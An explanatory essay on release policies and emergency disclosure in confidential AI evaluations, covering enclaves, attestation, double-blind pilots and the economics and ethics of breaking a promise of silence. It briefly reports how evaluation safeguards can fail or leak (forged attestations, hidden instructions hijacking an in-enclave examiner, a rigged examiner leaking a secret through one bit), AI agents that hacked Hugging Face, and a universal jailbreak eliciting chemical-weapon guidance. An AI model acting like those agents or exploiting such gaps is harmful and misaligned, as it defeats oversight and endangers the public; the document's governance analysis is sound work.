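# Emergency Disclosure and Amendment of Release Rules in Confidential AI Evaluations

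## What a release policy is and where an emergency can arise

Companies that build advanced AI models often let outsiders test them, sometimes before launch. The tester may be a government institute or a nonprofit, and in principle could be a rival company or another state. Testers look for dangerous abilities, such as helping a user make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. The model and the test questions can both be valuable secrets, so the two sides often agree beforehand on a release policy, which sets out what information may leave the test, in what form, to whom and when. One part of the policy, the output schema, lists every permitted form of result. For example, a schema might allow only one of three risk levels for each hazard.

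Such rules cause little trouble when a test finds the kind of thing people expected. They become difficult to apply when the evaluator (the outside party that designs or runs the test, and whom the release policy binds) finds a danger that the output schema has no way to report. Withholding the finding may leave people exposed to a harm that a warning could have prevented, but disclosing it may discourage other developers from handing over secret models. Emergency disclosure means telling someone more than the ordinary output schema permits because a finding suggests grave and urgent harm. Very little published work on AI evaluation deals with it directly. Most of the practical experience comes from medicine, auditing, software security and treaty verification, which have older versions of the same problem.

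### Two sets of secrets

The model owner is the developer or state whose confidential model is under test. The owner's most obvious secret is the weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, put the cost of training the most advanced commercial models at tens of millions of dollars. They write that an owner may also want to hide the architecture, the training methods and data, and how the safeguards work. A leaked description of the safeguards helps people get round them.

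The evaluator's secrets get less attention. If test questions end up in a later model's training data, that model can score well without having the property the test is meant to measure. Questions about weapons or hacking can be dangerous in themselves. Even the scoring method may need to be kept secret. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, whose cars ran software that recognised the official emissions test from the steering position, speed and similar signs, and adjusted the emission controls accordingly. They point out that an AI developer would hardly need such software, since it usually knows when a test is taking place.

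They put the conflict in set notation. Pₘ is what the model owner wants to keep private, and Rₘ is what it needs to learn from the evaluator. Pₑ and Rₑ are the evaluator's counterparts. A privacy problem exists if Pₘ ∩ Rₑ is not empty, meaning that the evaluator needs something the owner wants to hide. If Pₑ ∩ Rₘ is not empty either, the problem is mutual. This second overlap is easy to miss because the owner has no real need to read the test questions. But the owner does want assurance that the evaluator is staying within agreed bounds, and the simplest way to get it is to watch.

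The notation describes the parties before the test, when neither has the finding. A finding comes from combining the owner's weights with the evaluator's questions, so a full description of it tends to reveal a little of both. The release policy has to assign the finding to someone before anyone knows what it is.

In ordinary practice, one side risks exposing its confidential material. The evaluator usually sends its questions through the owner's interface, where the owner could read them, and relies on a promise that nobody will log them. It is rarer for the owner to give the evaluator the model's weights. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) say in *Double Blind Evals* that they know of no case in which an outside evaluator received a frontier model's weights in readable form to keep a benchmark secret.

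### Enclaves and attestation

An enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, can avoid this problem because it is a hardware-isolated computing environment whose contents the machine's operator cannot read. As Trask and colleagues explain, the manufacturer burns secret numbers into the chip, and the chip derives a signing key from them. Each time an enclave starts, the chip also creates a new key for encrypting memory, and it destroys that key when the enclave stops. A cloud company that opened up its own server and read the memory would find scrambled data.

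That keeps the operator out, but the software inside the enclave could still send everything to a third party. The model owner and evaluator therefore rely on attestation, a hardware-signed statement of which code an enclave is running. As each layer of software loads, from the firmware up to the application, the system computes its hash, a short value that changes if even one character of the code changes. The chip signs the hashes together with a random number just supplied by the party doing the check, so that nobody can pass off an old statement as a new one. The model owner and evaluator each compare the hashes with those of the code they have reviewed, and send their secrets only if everything matches.

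Gloria Z (2026) describes the limits of attested enclaves in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*. Attestation establishes which program is running, but someone has to read the code to find out whether it follows the agreed policy. Anyone who controls the manufacturer's certification keys could forge a statement for any code. Physical attacks, which locked cages deter in ordinary commerce, become realistic between rival states, one of which may have the machines in its own building for months. An enclave therefore protects against parties who cannot break the chip or pressure its maker. That probably includes a company and a nonprofit but may not include two governments.

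In an emergency, the most important property of this machinery is its rigidity. If the code contains no instruction to release a fact, the fact stays inside the enclave, even if both parties now want it. Changing the code changes the fingerprint, and the other side's data will not go to an enclave with the wrong fingerprint.

### An example with 81 results

Suppose an evaluator tests a secret model for four hazards: biological weapons, chemical weapons, nuclear weapons and cyberattacks. The output schema allows "low", "medium" or "high" for each, so there are 3⁴ = 81 possible results. A single report can therefore carry at most log₂ 81 ≈ 6.3 bits of information, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Suppose also that 2% of the models tested this way have an alarming capability.

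This model is the one in fifty. Given public maps and equipment catalogues, it can work out which few substations a small group would have to wreck by hand to black out a region for months. The attack involves no pathogen, poison, warhead or hacking, so the correct entry in all four categories is "low". A reader who started with a 2% suspicion of the model would find this reassuring and become less suspicious, when they should be more so. The evaluator could enter "high" under cyberattacks to attract attention, but that would be false, and it would send the owner looking in the wrong place.

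### How a signed plan works

A written release policy needs a mechanism to carry it out. In the most fully worked-out designs, the two sides write a plan that is also the program, and the enclave runs only that plan. The examiner inside the enclave can be an open-weight language model, whose weights anyone can download, so both sides can study an identical copy beforehand.

1. One side drafts the plan and the other edits it. The plan is a chain of steps for inputs, queries and outputs. Each step is either ordinary code, which both sides sign word for word, or a prompt to a named language model together with written rules that the prompt or answer must satisfy.
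2. The enclave starts, creates a pair of encryption keys, and publishes the public one along with its attestation. Both parties check it.
3. Each party encrypts its private material with that public key and sends it in.
4. An input filter compares the submitted question with the agreed scope. A question outside the scope never runs.
5. The approved question runs on the private material.
6. An output filter inspects the answer, first with fixed code (a scan for personal details, say) and then against the policy. The recipient sees the answer only if it passes.

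The final gate can be ordinary code with no language model in it, and the parties can restrict it to releasing a single bit per run. No more than that gets out through the gate, however badly the model inside misbehaves, even if someone has hidden instructions in the data to hijack it. Repeated runs can release more. Identifying one result in the 81-result schema takes seven yes-or-no answers, since six can distinguish only 64 cases. A party with unlimited yes-or-no questions could eventually extract almost anything, so the plan also has to limit the number of runs.

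Signed plans can include appeals, because a language model will sometimes flag something harmless. The flagged party then has a fixed time to clear itself. It can make a minimal correction to the data, such as fixing a misspelling that caused the flag, and have the enclave run the check again. Or it can propose a further question whose answer would show that the flag was a mistake, such as whether an apparent public figure's name is actually an internal product name. Both kinds of appeal run inside the enclave under signed prompts, so that neither side can use them to smuggle data out or widen the search. A public ledger that nobody can rewrite records rejected attempts as well as successful ones, so it will show if someone keeps trying small changes until the flag disappears.

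This procedure is sensible for false alarms because whoever is falsely accused has the evidence to refute the accusation and wants to produce it. The substations are the opposite case because there was no flag, the owner has no reason to complain about four low ratings, and the evaluator does not know there is anything to appeal. A one-bit plan that reports whether any of the four hazards is high would correctly return "no". Designers can reserve one value of the schema, known as an alarm code, for "something grave that fits nowhere else", but they have to think of it before they sign. They can also arrange for a human evaluator with wide access to return periodically, look for questions nobody had thought of, and add them to the next plan.

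### The double-blind pilots of 2026

Most of this is still prototype work. The closest to a real case is a pair of pilots announced on 27 August 2026 in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). Outside evaluators tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without seeing its weights or showing Google their questions. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, used unreleased questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark maintained by the MLCommons consortium. The Singapore AI Safety Institute used its own private set of questions on harmful content in Singapore's context.

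In the procedure Trask and colleagues describe, the owner gathers the weights and the code that runs them, and the evaluator gathers its questions and scoring code. One party starts and pays for the enclave, which gives that party only one privilege, the power to switch it off. Each side asks the enclave for its signed fingerprint. If the two programs must fit together closely, each side can first put in a mock version of its asset for the other to practise on.

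Both parties then upload their real material. Either may black out passages of code that contain trade secrets, provided those passages call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. Each party reads the visible parts of the other's code and approves the code. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and releases the result to the party or parties they chose when they submitted the code.

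The pilot with AVERI fell somewhat short of this. Some of Google's code used proprietary components that the project could not replace, so not all of it could be inspected or checked against the approved list. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation, so the protection still depended partly on trusting Google, which it was supposed to make unnecessary. These weaknesses affect how well AVERI's questions were protected, but they matter less for emergencies than what happened at the other end of the test, where people read the answers.

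AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the outputs. Google DeepMind could see neither the questions nor the responses, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, an account by OpenMined, the nonprofit whose software ran the exchange. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) adds that AVERI gave Google a confidential report containing both prose and small-scale figures, and that nobody published a safety score. If the substation plans had appeared among the responses, AVERI would have known but Google would not. AVERI could presumably have told Google in the report, since it could contain prose. Telling anyone else would have been harder, and Trask and colleagues describe no procedure for it.

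An earlier trial gives some idea of how long such agreement takes. In 2024 Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, rehearsed an evaluation with staff of the AI company Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. The public model GPT-2 stood in for the secret model, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the secret questions. The researcher submitted the test code with explicit input, output and runtime policies, which both organisations reviewed and signed. With everybody on one call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, of which the transfer and computation took 1 minute and 11 seconds. The rest was spent reaching agreement, even though neither the model nor the data was sensitive. Legal agreements and code review were also the slow part of the 2026 pilots. Negotiating an extra disclosure in the middle of an emergency would probably take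 longer than 28 minutes.

### Who is in a position to know

Whether a person has seen the finding makes a large difference. In a sealed run, no one sees it. The evaluator sees only the permitted output and so cannot disclose more. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype of this kind. The model and the test go into an enclave, one aggregated result comes out, and an attestation ties that result to the fingerprints of the exact model, test code and dataset. The prototype ran a small model at under two words or word-fragments a second, against about 200 on an ordinary graphics processor, but speed looks like a temporary obstacle. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026), written for Tinfoil, a company that sells such enclaves, reports a test on a model of about 744 billion parameters. Enclave protection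 lengthened its running time by roughly a third, even with tools attached for inspecting the model's internal activity.

It is therefore a little misleading to say that an evaluator "finds" the substation plans in a sealed run. The plans exist for a while as text in encrypted memory, and a language model acting as examiner may even judge them alarming. The program then converts everything into four "low" results, and the enclave shuts down. Any decision about what should happen in such a case is a decision about the program, and the designers made it, perhaps without noticing, when they signed.

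In a supervised run, people read transcripts, as AVERI's staff did. The enclave still protects the weights and may still keep the questions from the owner. But the evaluator's employees know something that the schema does not let them disclose, and their silence depends on a promise.

Embedded evaluators work inside the company, where little besides their promise keeps what they see confidential. Three reviewers from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, spent six days on OpenAI's premises in 2026 after OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. MINT Research reports that they reconstructed the agents' message board from roughly 1,300 transcripts, under an agreed scope that excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training. Earlier that year, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to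 their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. While reviewing one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR's staff also read five passages left out of the public version, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

Law and reputation hold embedded evaluators to the release policy. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, list non-disclosure agreements, engagement letters, rules of engagement, escorts and on-site reading rooms among the usual safeguards. They also worry that evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry unwritten know-how from one to another. Unlike an enclave, which can erase its memory at the end of a test, an evaluator who has seen the substation plans will still know about them afterward and has to decide what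 to do.

### Six ways past the schema

People use words like "waiver" and "breach" loosely, but the differences matter in an emergency. The table defines each act and gives an instance from the example, now assuming that the evaluator's staff have read the transcripts.

| Act | Meaning | In the substation example |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency disclosure under a clause | A term of the release policy, the emergency clause, permits a defined extra disclosure under defined conditions. | The policy lets the evaluator phone a named official if a finding threatens many lives, and the evaluator phones. |
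| Breach | Someone makes a disclosure that the policy forbids and the other parties have not agreed to. | The policy has no such term, and the evaluator warns the electricity company anyway. |
| Waiver | The protected party consents to one disclosure that the policy would otherwise forbid. The policy stays as it was. | The owner agrees to a single call to the electricity company. |
| Amendment | The parties change the policy itself, which creates a new version. | They add physical infrastructure as a fifth hazard, and the schema grows from 81 results to 243. |
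| Expiry | A time limit in the policy runs out, and the duty of silence ends with it. | The policy protects the details for a year, and the evaluator publishes in the thirteenth month. |
| Legally compelled disclosure | A court, regulator or statute requires someone to disclose, whatever the policy provides. | A regulator with the power to do so orders the evaluator to hand over the transcripts. |

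A single phone call can be both an emergency disclosure and a breach of the release policy. The evaluator's reason for calling makes it an emergency disclosure, and it is also a breach if the policy, written months earlier, has no clause allowing it.

Waivers are more complicated than the table suggests, because a double-blind test protects at least two parties. A transcript contains both the model's answers and the evaluator's questions, which in AVERI's case came from MLCommons. The owner's consent covers only the owner's secrets. Requesting a waiver can also reveal a finding. If evaluators request one only when they have found something alarming, even a request without details raises the owner's estimate that they have found such a thing from 2% to near certainty.

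In a sealed run, most of the six routes to disclosure are useless by the time anyone would want them. A breach requires someone who knows the secret, and nobody does. The owner can sign a waiver, but the transcripts were lost when the enclave shut down, unless the plan required an encrypted copy. An amendment would catch the substation plans in the next run, but only if someone had another reason to think of electricity grids. Expiry would allow the publication of only the four "low" results, and a court could order the evaluator to produce only those results. The remaining route is the emergency clause, which in a sealed run has to be part of the code that both sides approved, so the people who wrote it did not know about the substations.

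## Why the rules are fixed before anyone sees the results

The parties have good reasons to agree on release rules before anyone sees the results. An owner wants to know the worst case before handing over a secret. People who decide what to report after seeing the results can choose what suits them. If comment is optional, readers draw conclusions from silence. A party may also no longer benefit from keeping a promise once the other side has relied on it, which gives the other side a reason not to rely on it. The drawback is that the parties know least about the model on the day they sign, and a week later the evaluator may know that the rules leave out something important.

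Writers on AI evaluation already discuss worst cases and selective reporting, but the best evidence on reporting comes from medicine and psychology. Economic theorists developed the arguments about silence and promises for sellers and governments, so applying those arguments to AI evaluators is an extrapolation.

### The owner's worst case

The participation argument has three premises:

1. Unless a law says otherwise, the owner decides whether to admit an evaluator and how much to show.
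2. The owner does not know what the evaluator will find, so it cannot put a price on disclosures left to the evaluator's judgement. It can only ask how much could possibly get out.
3. Rules fixed beforehand limit that amount. Rules that the evaluator can rewrite after the test do not.

If all three hold, owners faced with loose rules will admit fewer evaluators or show them less. Bucknall and colleagues report that many developers already hesitate to give outsiders deep access because of the security risk.

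The effect would probably be worst for the models that most need testing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an outside test is worth 10 to an owner and that the owner would lose 100 from an unrestricted disclosure. The owner will agree to a test only if it thinks the chance of such a disclosure is below 10%. An owner that puts the chance at 1% will agree, but one that puts it at 30%, because its staff have seen worrying behaviour, will not. Now suppose the policy limits any emergency disclosure to one government official, and that the owner would lose only 20 from this. The threshold rises to 50% and both owners agree. This is a reason to limit disclosure, but the limit can be well above zero.

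A strict limit on what an evaluator may disclose can also allow a deeper inspection, and an evaluator who insists on freedom to say more may be given less access. In the treaty-verification design in *If you can't trust then verify*, an auditing computer may analyse a sample of an AI system's traffic however it likes, even searching it for instructions for making bombs or viruses. The operator can tolerate this because the analysis covers a small fraction of the traffic and takes place in a secure environment. Only a signed message leaves that environment, confirming that the exchange was within the treaty and that the inputs reproduce the recorded output. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a similar arrangement, in which the inspected party submits confidential evidence to a secure environment that issues a disclosure "in a pre-agreed format".

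The ceiling limits how much information gets out, but not what it is about. A reader's comment on *Auditor in a box*, a write-up of a prototype for signed plans, shows how to exploit this. Suppose the examiner inside the enclave is a closed model that only the auditor trusts. It could secretly check whether the owner uses a certain training technique, then make a false accusation if so and report no problems if not. The owner would win the appeal, but the auditor would have learned the secret from a single permitted bit. The commenter thinks leaking a few bits may be acceptable. The comment also suggests using five models from auditing firms in five countries and releasing only what a majority supports, so that three would have to collude. An owner working out its worst case should still assume that the one bit reveals whatever it most wants to keep secret.

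Legislators can remove the first premise by making tests compulsory, since a developer that cannot refuse does not need to be persuaded. MINT Research reports that Illinois has partly done so. Under a law that its governor signed in July 2026, frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must commission independent compliance audits from January 2028 and publish summaries. But a duty to commission an audit still leaves much to negotiate, such as whether the auditor sees the weights or only documents, unless the law settles that too. Illinois also cannot require a foreign government to admit inspectors. The participation argument is therefore weakest for routine audits of large American companies and strongest between rival states, where no one can compel either side.

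### Choosing the results afterwards

A test of a large model produces thousands of answers, and many different summaries of them would be accurate. If the person choosing the summary has a stake in the outcome and has already seen the answers, the stake is likely to influence the choice. Readers cannot correct for this because they do not see the rejected summaries.

An owner that chooses what to release after seeing the results can make its model look better than it is. Trask and colleagues cite a finding by Singh and colleagues (2025) that one frontier lab tried 27 private variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, and then published the top scorer. Even if all 27 had been equally good and their scores had differed only by independent, normally distributed errors, the best score would on average have been about two standard deviations too high.

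A hostile evaluator can also make a harmless model look dangerous by running many checks and publicising only the alarms. If it runs 20 independent checks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it has a 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64% chance of getting at least one.

Recent guidance on AI evaluation warns against both practices. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a team that runs three trials and publishes only the one with a positive result. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed reporting standard, asks whether the people who built an evaluation first registered a public plan that covers the claims they meant to support and how they would select or exclude tasks.

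Psychologists have a stricter version of this, the registered report, in which a journal reviews a study's plan and decides whether to publish the study before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared the 71 registered reports published in psychology by November 2018 with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

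Some of that gap may have other causes. Authors were not randomly assigned to a format, and those with riskier hypotheses may have preferred registered reports. The format also binds the journal, which can no longer reject a paper for a dull result. The evidence that posting a plan reduces the share of positive results is much weaker for journals that can still reject papers on that basis. A release policy is closer to a registered report than to a posted plan, because it binds the owner as well as the evaluator.

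Medicine offers a good test of what happens when researchers register plans and hardly anyone enforces them. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) examined all 67 clinical trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They compared the outcomes in each paper with those the researchers had specified before the trial began. All five journals had endorsed a guideline requiring authors to report every planned outcome and declare any change.

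Only 76% of the planned primary outcomes, the main measures of whether a treatment works, were correctly reported as primary outcomes, and only 55% of the secondary outcomes were correctly reported. The papers also included 365 new outcomes without identifying them as new. Of the 67 trials, 58 broke the guideline, and Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter about each. The journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and the *Journal of the American Medical Association* published none. An enclave does not depend on editors in this way, because its program cannot release a result that the plan leaves out.

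The medical guideline does not ban unplanned results, so following it would not suppress a surprise like the substation plans. Goldacre and colleagues counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the researchers openly declared the change, since there are often good reasons for one. They added two measures at the end of their own study and said that they had done so. By that standard, an evaluator could report the four planned "low" ratings and then add a clearly labelled warning about substations without misleading anyone.

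The comparison with medicine has limits, though, because a new outcome in a medical paper does not usually reveal a trade secret, whereas a warning about a confidential model does. A disclosure can therefore be justified by the selection argument and still break the ceiling the owner relied on. A label also gives little protection against a rival that declares emergencies about its competitors' models and stays quiet about its friends'. Readers would see the label on each warning but would not know about the warnings the rival withheld.

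### What readers infer from silence

If the policy lets the evaluator add a comment whenever it likes, its silence also conveys information. In the extreme case, which economists call unraveling, silence conveys everything. Milgrom (1981) proved this in *Good News and Bad News* for a seller who can withhold facts about a product but cannot lie about them, and credited essentially the same argument to Sanford Grossman.

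A seller with the best possible product will prove it, because otherwise buyers would assume it was only average. Buyers then know that a silent seller does not have the best product. That gives the seller of the second-best product a reason to prove its quality, then the seller of the third-best, and so on. In the end only the seller of the worst product has nothing to gain by proving its quality, so buyers conclude that a silent seller has the worst product.

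The proof is short. Let θ be the product's quality, x the seller's evidence and r(x) the seller's report. The seller could always reveal everything, so the report must leave buyers with an estimate at least as high as the full evidence would:

E[θ | r(x)] ≥ E[θ | x] for every x.

Buyers understand the seller's strategy, so they are not fooled on average. Averaged over all the evidence the seller might have, both sides of the inequality equal E[θ], the buyers' estimate before any report. Since one side is never lower than the other, the two must be equal except in cases with zero probability. Buyers therefore end up with the same estimate as if they had seen all the evidence, and the seller gains nothing from selective reporting.

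Evaluators are unlikely to be so thorough, but partial unraveling can still be considerable. Suppose 20 of 1,000 models, or 2%, are alarming, and evaluators volunteer reassurance about 90% of the 980 harmless models and none of the alarming ones. That leaves 118 models unmentioned, made up of the 20 alarming ones and 98 harmless ones that were left out perhaps because a lawyer objected or somebody was busy. The chance that any one of these 118 is alarming is 20/118, or about 17%, so silence alone makes a reader who began at 2% more than eight times as suspicious.

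Suppose a share p of models is alarming and evaluators volunteer reassurance about a share v of the harmless ones. If evaluators say nothing about a model, the probability that it is alarming is p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − v)). The table keeps p at 2%.

| Harmless models that receive reassurance | Probability of alarm after silence |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2% |
| 50% | 4% |
| 90% | 17% |
| 99% | 67% |
| 100% | 100% |

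If evaluators volunteer reassurance every time results are good, readers can infer that silence means the results are bad. The more consistently evaluators do this, the more their silence reveals. A fixed policy aims for evaluators never to volunteer anything, so that readers learn nothing from their silence.

Optional comment would give the public a poor warning, although it would do so without anybody breaking a promise. The silence covers 98 harmless models and only 20 alarming ones, so most of the suspicion falls on owners whose models are fine. An electricity company also couldn't learn from a general suspicion that it should guard its substations.

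Unraveling also depends on conditions that may not hold. Milgrom assumes that communication costs nothing and that buyers can detect when the seller is withholding something. If outsiders do not know whether the evaluator's staff read any transcripts, they cannot tell whether silence means bad news or no news. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman study this kind of uncertainty in *Disclosure and Choice* (2014) and find that freedom to disclose can harm the person who has it.

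In one paper's example, a person chooses between a safe project worth 4 and a gamble equally likely to be worth 0 or 6. Observers cannot see the choice, and the person may or may not obtain proof of the outcome. If observers expect the safe project, they will value an undisclosed outcome at 4. The person then does better by taking the gamble, showing any proof of a 6 and hiding any proof of a 0. Observers anticipate this, so choosing the safe project cannot be an equilibrium. If the chance of obtaining proof is no more than one half, the person always gambles and receives an average of 3 instead of 4. A binding commitment to a disclosure policy that ignores the result would bring the average back to 4. An AI developer that can publish good evaluations and withhold bad ones may face a similar temptation, in which case fixed rules could benefit the developer itself.

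Readers can still infer something from silence under a fixed policy. If the policy contains an emergency clause, readers will be slightly reassured when nobody uses it, but the parties can work out that effect before they sign. They may forget that a sudden request to amend the policy can also reveal a finding. Developers who refuse outside tests will also look suspicious once most others accept them, so some owners may agree to testing even though the participation argument implies they would stay away.

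### Promises that become costly to keep

Suppose an evaluator sincerely promises to stay within the output schema, and its staff then read the substation plans. At that point, a warning prevents harm and seems to have little downside, because the owner has already taken part. But future owners can predict this reasoning, so they may not believe the next promise.

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gave the problem its best-known form. Suppose a government wants no houses on a flood plain but would build levees if houses were already there. If it could convince people that it would never build the levees, they would live elsewhere. But people know that it would give in, so they build the houses and the government builds the levees. Patents are closer to the case of a secret model. Once an invention exists, society gains by letting everyone copy it, but inventors who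 expected that would invent less.

Kydland and Prescott use a two-period example to show the source of the problem. In the evaluation version, owners first decide whether to admit an evaluator, and the evaluator then decides how much to disclose. An evaluator who chooses what is best in the second period treats the owners' decision as settled. The best overall plan also includes a term for how far expected disclosure changes the owners' decision, multiplied by how much that decision matters. This term is zero only if owners do not care what evaluators will disclose or if their participation has no value. Kydland and Prescott stress that the problem arises even when policymakers know the effects of their actions and everybody agrees on the goal, so it does not depend on policymakers being "stupid or evil".

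Suppose, to use invented numbers again, that 100 owners each have one model and that two of the models are alarming. An ordinary test of each model is worth 10 to the public, and a warning about an alarming model is worth a further 100. If evaluators always stay within the schema and every owner takes part, the public gains 100 × 10 = 1,000. If evaluators warn whenever it seems best and every owner still takes part, the public gains 1,200. But if a typical half of the owners stay away, the gain falls to 600. Letting evaluators warn at their discretion is worse for the public than holding them to the schema once more than a sixth of owners leave, if those who leave are typical. It is also worse if only the two owners with alarming models leave, since the remaining 98 tests are worth 980.

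A rule of silence can do better than discretion because owners act first, based on what they expect the evaluator to do, and an evaluator that keeps its options open cannot make them expect silence. Without considering this, one might conclude that discretion should never do worse than the rule, since an evaluator with discretion can always choose to keep quiet. The economist Stanley Fischer notes that this apparent advantage of discretion weakened the case for fixed monetary rules until 1977.

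A harder objection is that the emergency may be much larger. If a warning is worth 10,000 instead of 100, as it might be for a blackout lasting months, discretion with full participation yields 21,000. Discretion is then better than silence unless more than 95% of owners leave, again assuming that those who leave are typical. If the two owners with alarming models are the ones who leave, the total is 980 however valuable a warning would have been. The result therefore depends largely on whether owners know what their models can do. An owner who suspects a biological-weapons problem might stay away for that reason. The time-inconsistency argument is weakest for dangers that nobody foresaw. If nobody thought of substations when writing the schema, the owner probably did not think of them either and had no reason to stay away.

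Kydland and Prescott allowed for emergencies but did not say who would declare one. They wanted rules simple enough for everyone to see when a policymaker departed from them, and suggested making the rules slow to change "in all but emergency situations", for example with a two-year delay before new rules took effect.

The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains that a rule can set out different responses to different circumstances, provided it does so beforehand. An emergency clause is such a rule, so the parties need not choose between complete silence and complete discretion. The clause may even be more believable than a promise of total silence, because an evaluator who is allowed to warn one official has less reason to break the agreement when lives are at stake.

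### Dangers nobody listed

Economists call a contract incomplete when it does not settle what should happen in some situation that could arise. Nearly all contracts are incomplete, and this is the most general objection to fixing a release policy in advance. The policy can cover only the dangers its drafters imagined, and the worst danger in a new model may not be among them. The rules will then sometimes require an outcome that neither side would have chosen. If someone had mentioned substations on the day of signing, the owner and the evaluator would probably both have agreed to allow a warning.

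The problem is worse in a sealed run. People who find a gap in an ordinary contract can discuss it or go to court, but the program in the enclave continues past a gap and reports four "low" ratings.

People can also disagree about terms they did write down. *Designing for Secure Enclave Collaboration* draws on interviews and workshops held between 2021 and 2023 with AI labs, campaign groups, policy advisers and academics. Even when the enclaves worked as intended, the collaborations struggled with the burden of governance and with enforcing ambiguous policies.

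This is a good objection to any policy that only lists hazards. It also undermines the idea that following the rules literally always respects what the parties wanted. But it does not show that they should wait for the results before fixing the rules, because a policy can cover an unknown danger without describing it. For example, the parties could agree that the evaluator may report any finding of a danger likely to kill more than 100 people, in no more than two sentences, to one named official. Nobody would have to think of substations beforehand. The owner would know the most that could be disclosed and to whom, and nobody could adjust the conditions to fit the result.

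But someone would still have to judge whether a finding was likely to lead to 100 deaths, and no policy can settle that in advance. The danger might be exaggerated by a rival or played down by a timid evaluator. Even the most careful policy therefore leaves some discretion, and the parties have to decide whom to trust with it. In a sealed run, the language model acting as examiner may be the only candidate.

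A gap in the contract does not automatically give the evaluator the right to fill it. The owner could reasonably say that it agreed only to four ratings and would have refused the test on any other terms. If the policy has no emergency clause, economists can estimate how much a breach would harm future evaluations, but it is a moral question whether the evaluator's staff, having read the transcripts, have a duty to warn people anyway.

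## Whether a duty to warn can override the promise

Suppose that the evaluator's staff have read the substation plans, the release policy has no emergency clause, and the four "low" ratings have already gone out. The argument for telling someone anyway has six premises:

1. The harm would be grave.
2. It is likely, and it is near.
3. The evaluator knows of the danger, and the people who could act on it do not.
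4. Disclosure would reduce the harm.
5. No route that the policy permits would reduce it in time.
6. A promise of silence does not bind in such a case.

If all six are true, the staff may speak, and arguably must. Writers on AI evaluation have hardly discussed this argument. The best sources on it are moral philosophy and the law on psychotherapists, who are also told of dangers in confidence.

### Testing the argument on the substations

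A blackout lasting months would shut down water pumps and hospitals, so the harm is grave. But some of the danger existed before the test, because the maps and equipment catalogues are public and a skilled group could have worked out the same plan alone. The evaluator has learned only how much easier the model makes the planning.

The example is weakest on likelihood and timing, because a model's ability to plan an attack doesn't mean that anyone intends to carry one out. If the owner launches the model to millions of users on Monday, someone may well ask it about substations within weeks. But if the launch is six months away and the model runs only on the owner's servers, the staff have months to argue with the owner.

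The staff may also know less than they think. The plan they read looks workable, but unless one of them is a grid engineer, they cannot tell whether it picks the right substations. Showing it to an engineer would help them find out, but would itself be a disclosure. The electricity company probably knows its weak points already, but may not know that strangers will soon be able to find them by asking an AI model.

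How much a warning would help depends on who receives it. The owner can delay the launch or train the model to refuse, and the electricity company can post guards, but an official with no procedure for such warnings may do nothing. *The Tarasoff Rule* (Johnson, Persad and Sisti, 2014) cites a survey of police officers in Michigan and North Carolina about warnings from mental health professionals. About 45% of stations had received at least one, but only 24% of officers said their station had a policy on when and how to warn potential victims.

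The premise about permitted routes often fails, because the staff can ask the owner for a waiver. They can also ask for permission to tell the owner, which reveals none of the owner's secrets. An evaluator that wrote its own questions can give up their secrecy. An owner might still prefer not to know. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, cite legal scholars who warn that a written record of a model's risks could help people sue its developer.

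An owner may also fail to answer. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed the developer SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards on many kinds of harmful request. The email included redacted evidence that the model would give step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply. If an owner is silent for long enough, the permitted route has failed, which raises the question of whether the evaluator may tell anyone else.

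One can plausibly say that the promise never covered an emergency nobody considered when it was made. But if the evaluator asked for an emergency clause and the owner refused, the promise does cover the finding, and the staff need a reason to break it.

### Conflicting duties

The British philosopher W. D. Ross gave the best-known account of how a promise can be binding and still be overridden. In *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, Ross (1930) imagines having promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose, and says he would feel justified in missing the appointment to prevent a serious accident or help its victims. The promise still counts, but the duty to relieve distress outweighs it on that occasion. Ross calls both prima facie duties, meaning that each would determine what he should do if no other moral consideration applied.

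Ross would keep a promise even if breaking it would do just as much good, and would break it only when the good at stake is very great and the promise "comparatively trivial". A release policy is much weightier than an appointment with a friend, because the owner relied on it when handing over a valuable secret. Ross also thinks the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to help them, and a mistaken warning could injure the owner badly. The substation staff would therefore need a stronger reason to break the policy than Ross needed to miss the appointment, though the threat of a months-long blackout may well be strong enough.

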